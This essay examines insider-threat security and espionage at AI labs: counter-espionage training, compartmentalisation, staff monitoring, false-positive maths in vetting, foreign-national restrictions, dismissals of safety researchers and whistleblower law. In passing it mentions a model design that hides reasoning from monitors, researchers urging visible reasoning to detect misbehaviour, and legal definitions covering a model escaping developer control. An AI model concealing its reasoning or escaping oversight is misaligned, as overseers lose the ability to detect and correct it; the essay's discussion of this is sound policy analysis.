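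Brockman's admission about Hugging Face describes a competence failure, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that admitting one is wise if the description is true. But leaders have an incentive to describe any failure this way. In the experiments, students rated the accountant differently for the same faulty tax return, depending on what they believed about her motives.

The employees who emailed executives about monitoring before the attack have particular reason to ask whether this description is complete. An outside report on who had warned whom, and on what the executives believed about the models at the time, would help them decide.

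## How watching, vetting and restricting staff affects trust

After a lab admits a breach, most ways of preventing another involve watching, checking or restricting its own staff. Employees can take the same control as protection or as an accusation. *The fragility of trust in digital workplace surveillance* links their reaction to how much they already trust the people in charge.

### Counter-espionage training

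In one OpenAI training scenario, a stranger with a child keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, asks about work, and turns out to be a spy. The Wall Street Journal described the training in an October 2026 article carried by Mint. It called the story a scenario, so it may not have happened to anyone.

People familiar with the training told the Journal that OpenAI also warns staff about outsiders who offer money, eavesdrop in cafés or try to seduce them. In one story it tells staff, spies sent a blonde woman with champagne to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then a red-haired woman when he declined, and then a young man. OpenAI asks employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use screen protectors on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after use. Anthropic and Google have given employees similar warnings.

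This training is cheap. It discourages careless talk and helps employees recognise an approach before they have said anything useful, but it won't stop someone who has already decided to steal.

Most employees probably don't resent being told that spies may target them, since the warning treats them as possible victims. OpenAI's rule about wiping whiteboards is more awkward, because the reported reason for it, that kitchen and cleaning staff might be compromised, casts suspicion on some of the lowest-paid people in the building. The company could have given the less insulting reason that wiping whiteboards stops anyone who walks past from reading them.

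Whether the training works also depends on how the lab treats employees who report an approach. Someone who realises after six months that a friend from the playground is a spy has to admit to six months of conversations when she reports it. She is much more likely to do so if she expects help than if she expects to lose her job. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs tell regulators whether employees who think someone is targeting them can report it confidentially.

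### Compartmentalisation and physical controls

OpenAI called one of its systems of compartmentalisation "information tenting". McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, a summary of a 2025 Financial Times report, that while OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model in 2024, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. "You either had everything or nothing," said one person familiar with the policy, which OpenAI later refined.

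If a hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers who can all talk freely about their work, for example, there are 499,500 possible pairs of colleagues who might combine their ideas. If the lab divides them into 20 sealed groups of 50, only 24,500 pairs remain. A spy in one group can then reach about 5% of the research, but about 95% of the pairs can no longer discuss their work. The real loss is smaller, because most of those conversations would never have happened or would have produced nothing, but no one can tell in advance which ones would have mattered.

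Staff who complain about "everything or nothing" can still want compartments. A researcher may need one result from another group without needing its code, and a lab can make compartments less of a hindrance by letting her request the result and get an answer within a day. Without such a procedure, people are likely to share things informally, which defeats the purpose of the compartments.

McKay also reported that OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners in some office areas, kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers, and blocked unapproved connections to outside networks. A fingerprint scanner would have made it harder for Ding's colleague at Google to scan a badge on his behalf. Keeping computers offline stops remote hackers, and the network rule makes it harder for insiders to upload files. None of these measures stops an insider from photographing a screen or recording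 a meeting.

It is unclear how much of this OpenAI still does. The company says it still restricts access to much of its most sensitive work, but the July 2026 break-in at the monorepo showed that the offline computers did not hold everything of value. According to prosecutors, Alfozan got into the executive conference room, so if OpenAI still uses the scanners, they either did not cover that room or did not keep him out.

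Fingerprint scanners probably do little more than irritate staff, although an employee cannot replace her fingerprints if somebody steals the company's records of them. Compartments change how colleagues treat each other more than scanners do. Someone left out of an important project may think the company doubts her loyalty, when in fact she doesn't need the information. Managers can prevent some of these misunderstandings by publishing the rule for who gets access and applying it to senior people as well.

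### Monitoring by insider-risk teams

A lab can watch how employees use their access. OpenAI has advertised for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* to write rules that detect abuse of access and theft of intellectual property, automate investigations, and give evidence to the human resources and legal departments. It wants applicants who can "balance preventative controls with user friction", so it at least recognises that controls get in the way of work.

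Monitoring can catch an employee who becomes a threat after being hired. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up Above Security sells tools for detecting insider risk, told the Journal that companies tend to verify people's identity and then trust them, and so miss threats that develop over time. Nahum has a commercial interest in this claim, but Ding's case supports it. Ding began taking files years after Google hired him, so even a perfect background check might have found nothing.

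Employees can reasonably worry when human resources is involved in monitoring. A log of who opened which file can be used to identify a spy, but also somebody who complained to a journalist or spent an afternoon looking for another job. Leaders could reduce this worry by adopting a written rule that investigators may use security logs only for security, and by having someone outside the chain of command check who searched the logs. An unwritten promise would do much less to reassure employees who already doubt their leaders' integrity.

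Anthropic has been candid about the limits of its defences. In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, it placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, its security standard for some of its more capable models. It wrote that stopping them would take more investment than it had made. Employees may find this alarming, but their leaders have not misled them about the weakness, and they can plan around it.

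Delaney and colleagues want labs to report how many people have each level of access to internal models and, as far as privacy law allows, how many they flag as possible insider threats. Labs would send most of this to regulators in confidence because a malicious insider could use the details. Labs could still give their own staff the yearly total of people flagged and cleared.

#### Research on monitored workers

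Researchers have studied electronic monitoring for decades, mostly in workplaces far less secretive than AI labs. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 independent samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*. They reported correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect link.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
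|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 16 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 34 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 32 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 11 |

These effects are small. If a company monitored half its staff and half its staff were dissatisfied, a correlation of −0.10 would mean that about 55% of the monitored employees were dissatisfied, compared with 45% of the others. Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples covering 23,461 workers and likewise found more stress and no evidence of better performance. The two analyses probably share many underlying studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

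The last row of the table is poor evidence about espionage, because "counterproductive behaviour" there means things like working slowly, wasting resources or humiliating a colleague. It also doesn't prove that monitoring makes people behave badly, since all but one of the samples came from field studies, and companies may monitor more closely where staff already misbehave.

Researchers who studied 200 US employees concluded that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct because they shift the responsibility onto whoever is watching (Fortune, 2022). At a lab, an engineer who assumes that the security team sees everything might not mention a colleague's odd downloads.

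How a company uses monitoring seems to matter. In the analysis by Siegel and colleagues, monitoring had a correlation of −0.25 with job satisfaction when employees also had performance targets and −0.08 when they did not. Only two samples included targets, so this is tentative, but it suggests that a lab should not use its security logs to measure how hard people work. The findings on performance are otherwise a weak objection to security monitoring, which exists to catch thieves. A lab could reasonably accept slightly more stress if monitoring does catch them, which these studies did not test.

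#### Support as a defence against insiders

CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has studied whether treating employees well reduces insider threats. Moore argues in *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* that companies can make the threat worse by relying too heavily on forcing employees to behave. He recommends adding positive incentives, including more engaging work and stronger perceived organisational support (employees' belief that their employer values them and cares about their welfare).

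*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* argues that a company which keeps tightening its controls will eventually use up its employees' goodwill, so controls alone can provide only limited security. The reasoning is that people resist losing freedom and privacy, a reaction psychologists call reactance.

CERT's *Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threat (2016)* drew on only three insider incidents and a survey of organisations, and the researchers called it a first step. The Software Engineering Institute (2016) published a longer report modelling how dissatisfaction leads to insider threats, but a model built on three cases can't establish how much treating staff well reduces those threats.

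CERT's work also concerned disgruntled insiders. A kind manager won't dissuade a foreign agent who joined a lab to steal from it. Support could still help indirectly, since colleagues who feel loyal to the company may be more willing to report what they notice. Support probably helps most with an employee under threat, who needs a reason to come forward.

### Background checks and false alarms

By June 2024, Google and OpenAI had begun screening staff and applicants more closely, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. The venture capital firm Sequoia also encouraged some companies it had invested in to do more vetting. One supplier, Strider Technologies, uses AI and data about how foreign agents target companies to flag people for further checks, according to Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid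 Fear of China Spying*.

An ordinary commercial background check covers little more than criminal records and past jobs. Gekker and colleagues argue that it won't reveal whether someone has debts that make him easy to bribe, or contacts in a foreign intelligence service. They want to adapt the US government's checks for security clearances, which cover finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, patterns of mental health treatment and social media. Some of these checks involve a polygraph.

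These checks would probably catch more people than a search of criminal records, but they are far more intrusive. If employees think that seeing a therapist could cost them access to their work, some may stop going. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict vetting can slow research and make it harder for a lab to attract talented people. They also want companies to repeat the checks periodically, so employees could never be sure they were done with them.

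Even a very good test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that a lab has 5,000 employees, three of whom are foreign agents. Its test catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

3 × 0.90 = 2.7 agents flagged

4,997 × 0.01 ≈ 50 innocent employees flagged

The lab now has a list of about 53 people, and roughly 95% of them have done nothing wrong. Real tests are likely to be less accurate than this one.

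The flag is still useful because it raises the probability that an employee is an agent from 1 in 1,667 to about 1 in 20. That justifies a closer look at what he has been doing, but dismissing him or telling his team about the flag would probably harm an innocent person.

A second test with the same accuracy would leave an average of about 2.4 agents and 0.5 innocent people on the list, so more than 80% of those remaining would be agents. But this works only if the second test's mistakes are independent of the first's. If the first test flagged a man because his brother works for the Saudi government, an investigator learns nothing new by counting the brother against him again. She would learn much more by checking whether he copied files he had no reason to open.

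If each quiet review took 20 hours, checking all 53 people would take 1,060 hours, or about half a working year for one investigator. Suspending everyone on the list would take about 50 innocent employees away from their work and give their colleagues reason to distrust them. It would be better to limit each employee's access to the most sensitive files during the review, tell very few people about it, and clear the employee's record when it ends.

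Continuous monitoring makes false alarms more common. If the lab ran the same test every month and its mistakes were independent from month to month, an innocent employee's chance of being flagged at least once in a year would be 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. Nearly 570 innocent people would be flagged, and some of them would find out about it.

### The dispute over foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to let any foreign person use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees from the models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American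 labs from the most advanced models, until the industry objected.

Coxon, the researcher who is 90% certain that rival spies are inside the labs, favours permanent restrictions, including mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in aerospace, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security vulnerability, and alleged that some share secrets with Beijing. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has also warned about foreign nationals at AI companies. She said a spy could do harm without stealing a whole model, by reporting what a lab was working on and who its partners were, according to Mint.

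The best argument for closer vetting is that governments can put pressure on foreign employees, even loyal ones. A government can threaten relatives who live within its reach, and it may control whether an employee can go home to visit them. A security analyst quoted by Saxena said that ties to certain countries can leave people open to exploitation even if they mean their company no harm. If so, people with such ties may be more likely to be working for a foreign state, and a lab that refused to consider those ties would be ignoring relevant evidence.

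Ties abroad are a better guide to risk than citizenship. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California. Foreign states also recruit US citizens such as Ahmad Abouammo, who passed Twitter users' information to Saudi Arabia in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Suppose that 1,500 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example are foreign nationals, and that two of the three agents are among them. A foreign national is then more than four times as likely as an American colleague to be an agent. If the lab screens only the foreign nationals, it flags 1.8 agents on average and about 15 innocent people, and it cannot catch the American agent. Of those flagged, 89% are innocent. That is slightly more accurate than in the earlier example, but the lab catches fewer agents and has told 1,500 people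 that it considers them suspects.

Those people may be hard to replace. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them will be US citizens by now, so a rule about nationality would affect fewer than 70%. The article also cites a finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. China actively recruits such people, and a researcher turned away by an American lab could end up helping a Chinese competitor.

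Suspicion also harms people who stay. PYMNTS noted concerns about growing xenophobia at technology companies, where many skilled workers have Asian ancestry. An employee who expects her managers to suspect her because of where she was born has less reason to tell them that somebody has threatened her parents, so the lab may miss a warning it badly needs.

#### What US law allows

A lab generally cannot refuse to hire people because they are from China. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers to discriminate by national origin, with a narrow exception for jobs subject to government security requirements. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids most employers to reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. That citizenship rule does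 not protect people on temporary work visas, though Title VII still does. OpenAI says in its job advertisement that it does not discriminate by national origin.

Export law, by contrast, can require companies to restrict employees' work by nationality. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a licence. Firms in defence and semiconductors have worked under this rule for decades, according to Just Security. There are exceptions for nationals of some partner countries but no comparable one for Chinese nationals. When a licence is needed, the employee has to stay away from the controlled work until it arrives. Under the stricter rules for military technology, the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals.

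These export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so they would not have restricted Alfozan, who was a permanent resident. A lab that relied on them to keep out spies would be using them for a purpose they weren't written for.

Just Security proposes that labs vet people according to the harm they could do. For most employees, labs would check only immigration status and government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models, or test whether models could help make weapons, would answer questions about their travel, business ties and contacts abroad. The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face checks similar to those for a government clearance. This is fairer than a ban, because the vetting depends first on the job and then on a person's conduct and contacts. It will still burden people with families abroad more than others.

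California law complicates deeper checks. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background must tell the person, get their written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counter-intelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give labs only a recommendation about access.

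Lyons has a point, since the report could tell a real agent how investigators found him. But an innocent employee may need the same report to explain that investigators have confused her with somebody else. If 19 out of 20 flagged people are innocent, the right to correct a mistake matters a great deal. A lab that accepts secret recommendations should at least let employees appeal to someone who can read the evidence and overrule the recommendation.

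### Open research and staff who want tighter controls

All these controls work against the fairly open research culture that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep. Universities have the same problem. *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (2025), written by the US standards agency NIST for universities and other research organisations, describes welcoming international scientists as a source of American strength, but also says it is necessary to manage the risk of foreign influence. It includes a matrix for judging that risk, so people don't have to treat every foreign collaboration alike.

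Some staff want tighter controls on information. At OpenAI, many of the complaints have been that too many people could read too much. The available evidence doesn't show whether the employees who complained about this outnumber those who found tenting unworkable, and one person could easily hold both opinions.

Employees also have a selfish reason to want good controls, which can help clear them if something is stolen. If 5,000 people could have opened a stolen file and the lab kept no record of who did, all 5,000 are suspects, and investigators may be tempted to start with the foreign staff. If only 50 people had access and the lab logged each use, the other 4,950 are largely cleared, and most of the 50 can show that they never opened the file.

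## Dismissals over confidential information and legal protection for those who speak up

Access logs can clear an employee suspected of stealing a file, but they are less useful for establishing what she told someone outside the company. OpenAI dismissed two researchers in 2024 and three in 2026 over how they had handled confidential information. Four of the five had been pressing the company on security or safety, and believe they lost their jobs for it. OpenAI denies that this was the reason. Remaining staff who are careful with secrets can criticise the company safely if OpenAI's account is right, but may still risk dismissal if the researchers' account is.

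### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account he gave in a podcast interview in June 2024. In an internal memo, he called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident at OpenAI, he sent it to a couple of board members.

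He said that the board then pressed executives about security, that the executives were very unhappy with him, and that human resources (HR) gave him an official warning. According to him in the same interview, HR had said it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. He admitted he could have been more diplomatic.

The New York Times reported a different order of events, in which he sent the memo after the 2023 hack of OpenAI's messaging systems. If he and the Times mean the same incident, he could have written the memo before it and sent it to the board afterwards. But OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company had dealt with that hack and informed the board before he joined. If she is right, he must mean a later incident. The order matters because a memo written after a breach may only have repeated what the breach had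 made obvious, instead of correctly warning of it in advance.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 after an internal investigation into leaks. At the time it was unclear what information the company thought they had leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he had written a document on preparedness, safety and security, removed anything sensitive and shared it with outside researchers, which he describes as normal at OpenAI then. The company reportedly objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, though it had already said publicly that it wanted to solve the problem of controlling such systems within four years.

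He also says OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason he got "a firing and not a warning". This is hard to reconcile with Bourgeois's statement to the Times that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". If OpenAI did tell him the memo was the reason, then it determined the penalty, even if sharing the document was a real breach.

OpenAI's leaders may also have had a motive unrelated to security. Aschenbrenner says that before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he was loyal to the company and what he had been doing when the board removed Altman in November 2023. He was one of the few employees who did not sign the letter demanding Altman's return. Dismissing him for that would have been unfair, but it would be weak evidence of how OpenAI treats people who warn about spies.

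### Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni

The 2026 dismissals followed a leak to the press. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on safety and had argued inside OpenAI for keeping models' reasoning visible, so that people could check it for signs of misbehaviour.

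*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. In September OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the encrypted app Signal to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

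Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI faulted how he had communicated with METR but didn't tell him what he had said wrong or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, so Korbak also had a work reason to talk to him, and they talked on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal.

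Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sending it.

Wang said she was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues say she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes its objection harder to identify.

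All three deny leaking to The Information or giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. It also said it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him differs. OpenAI later told the Journal that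 it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. They complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the employees' warnings before the Hugging Face attack. The Democrats could not compel answers in October, but they gain subpoena power when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

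The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on 16 November. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors get no access to Slack and can talk only to certain staff. All three researchers see these limits as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access.

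### Why outsiders cannot settle these disputes

OpenAI says that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. It may have good reasons, since publishing its evidence could reveal the leaked secret, expose a colleague who reported the leak, or invite a lawsuit. Even thezvi, who criticizes the company in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that there could be legal, ethical and practical obstacles to explaining the decision. However, an employer with no good evidence could also say that it keeps such matters private.

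Dismissals for leaking and dismissals in retaliation can also leave much the same evidence. Employees who worry about security often discuss it with outside experts, so they have more chances than their colleagues to break a rule about outside contacts. An employer who wants to get rid of a critic may therefore be able to cite a real violation.

Proof that a dismissed employee broke a rule doesn't show why she was dismissed. In an invented example, a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are outspoken critics, and 40% of critics and non-critics alike have discussed work on an unapproved messaging app. If the lab searches only the critics' phones, it will find about 40 violators and miss the other 360. It could then dismiss those 40 critics with good evidence against each and still be retaliating against them for speaking up.

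The disappearing messages show how ambiguous the evidence can be. A leaker might use them to destroy evidence, but they also protect confidential conversations if someone steals a phone. Korbak told the Journal that they are considered a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that an employee is a leaker, and that 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent safety researchers use disappearing messages. After finding them, the investigator should put the chance at:

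(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%

This is hardly more than before. Disappearing messages also destroy what might have proved an innocent employee's account.

In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni said that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation", mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. That explanation would involve neither a leak nor retaliation, since investigators who fear leaks can misread innocent behaviour without wanting to punish anybody.

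### Evidence that would separate leaks from retaliation

Better evidence would come from the employer's written reasons for the dismissal, the rule it applied, how it treated similar breaches, the timing, and an independent review.

#### Written reasons

An employer who gives written reasons when dismissing someone can't easily change them later. The employee already knows what she did, so confidentiality is a poor excuse for withholding the reasons from her unless they would expose a witness or an open investigation. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly why it was dismissing him, but no written record of that conversation is public. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say nobody gave them a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

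In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that the reasons given to the three were weak and differed from person to person, which made them look like pretexts. The differences alone prove little, because one investigation can turn up three different violations. OpenAI's later reference to a further breach of trust is more troubling, because the company did not say what the breach was or whether it had told the three about it. If it hadn't told them, they had no chance to answer the accusation.

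#### A named rule

Employees can only follow a rule they know about. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about whether a planning date was confidential, and OpenAI has not published the rule he broke. In 2026, OpenAI said its policies were clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. OpenAI has identified one specific problem, which is that it had not approved Signal. It is unknown whether OpenAI told staff this before it looked at their phones.

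#### Equal treatment

The best comparison would be with employees who also shared documents outside the company but had not criticised it. Aschenbrenner says that people at OpenAI commonly shared documents with outside researchers for feedback. If so, OpenAI's records should show whether it warned or dismissed any of the others. Izmailov's dismissal can't be used for this comparison because nobody has made public what he did.

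The Journal reported that the security team questioned other employees besides the three, and how OpenAI treated those others may offer a comparison for the 2026 case. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. Otherwise, its decision would look much more consistent. Their names and what investigators found on their phones are not public.

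#### Timing

By Aschenbrenner's account, the HR warning came after he approached the board, so the timing fits his explanation of the warning. It fits his explanation of the dismissal less well, because he was dismissed several months later, after he had shared the other document.

The three researchers had criticised OpenAI openly for some time without losing their jobs. The investigation began within weeks of the article about Astra, which supports OpenAI's claim that it was looking for a leak. But METR had published its embarrassing report on the Hugging Face attack only six days before that article, so an angry executive would have had a motive to retaliate at almost the same time. The recording device probably didn't prompt the investigation, since OpenAI found it on about 30 September and had examined the researchers' phones about a week before it dismissed them.

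#### Independent review

A reviewer would need to read all the evidence, interview the employee, and reach a decision that executives could not change. No such review of either case is public. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, but the public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders. The company could ask a retired judge to examine the file and publish only the conclusion, which would protect its secrets and the privacy of everyone involved.

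On the public evidence, Aschenbrenner has the stronger claim that he was fired for raising security concerns, because he says the company told him so. But this rests on his account, which OpenAI disputes. The 2026 case is more uncertain. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, but its conclusions are hard to trust because it gave no written reasons.

### Whether the dismissals have silenced staff

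Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, though frightened colleagues might confide in him. Thezvi noted that OpenAI employees had not commented publicly on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, but they may also have been respecting their colleagues' privacy or following a lawyer's advice.

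Aschenbrenner's dismissal evidently did not silence everyone. Two years later, while still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The petition that 394 of their colleagues signed is further evidence that many staff felt able to disagree in public. But Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI faulted them for private contact with outside organisations, which carries a different risk from public statements.

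Staff may become more cautious even if OpenAI did nothing wrong in dismissing their colleagues, because they can't see its evidence. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in shares if the company dismissed her. If she thinks that talking to an outside assessor carries a 1% risk of dismissal, the expected cost is $20,000. If unexplained dismissals raise her estimate to 5%, the expected cost is $100,000, and she may decide to say nothing. A clear rule about what she could discuss would lower her estimate again without OpenAI having to reveal anything about her former colleagues.

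Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". OpenAI could test this by comparing how many concerns staff raised and how many conversations they had with outside assessors before and after October. However, a fall in reports could also mean that security had improved, and a rise could come from new incidents.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

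Employees who left OpenAI once risked losing money if they criticised it. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign agreements never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

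OpenAI said it had removed the non-disparagement terms. Whistleblowers nonetheless complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance, non-disclosure and employee agreements were illegally restrictive (Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*). In August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley asked for documents proving that employees could now take concerns to federal regulators without penalty (Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024)).

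That June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which is reprinted in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, whereas a current Google DeepMind employee gave his name. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the claim that OpenAI's staff were afraid at the time.

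The signatories asked companies to end agreements forbidding criticism over risks, create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

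More than two years later, the most visible change is in the agreements. Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their complaints within about a week of leaving, so any agreements they had signed did not stop them. The request about publishing confidential information is still the hardest for a company to accept, because spies can also use a published weakness.

### What the law protects

An engineer who reports weak defences before anything has been stolen often can't point to an injury or a victim. The table shows whether three sets of rules would protect her.

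| Rules | Protection for reporting weak defences before harm | Whom she may tell |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if she reasonably believes the lab is violating the act, for instance by breaking its published security plan, or that its activities create a danger of mass harm | The state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague covered by the act who can investigate or fix the problem |
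| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes, explicitly, including weaknesses that could let a foreign entity steal AI technology | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or her employer |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if she has reasonable grounds to think the lab is breaching, or is likely to breach, its legal duty to protect its most capable models | Her employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public only in limited circumstances |

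#### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its own whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who protects model weights may well qualify, but a product engineer who notices an unsecured code repository probably doesn't.

One way to gain protection is to report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do something on a short list, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition covers how a lab stores its models as well as how it uses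 them, but an employee who reports poor storage would have to connect it to a disaster of that size. The theft of a valuable training method would rarely qualify.

The other way is more useful for security. A lab with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased model weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that the lab is breaking this part of its framework can therefore report it with legal protection, even before a thief exploits the weakness. The protection depends on what the lab promised. If the lab promised little, terrible security might not violate the framework, which need not cover algorithmic secrets at all.

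An older California law protects employees generally, including that product engineer, when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to a public agency or to someone at work with the authority to deal with it. She could probably use it to report a breach of SB 53's requirements. It wouldn't help if the lab's security was weak but legal.

SB 53 also makes it harder for a lab to dismiss a whistleblower on a pretext. If an employee proves that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Written reasons and records of similar cases would then matter a great deal. Aschenbrenner lost his job before the act existed. The act would not protect Korbak and Balesni just for talking to METR or Greenblatt, because neither is on its list of protected recipients,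 though any earlier warnings they gave their managers might be protected.

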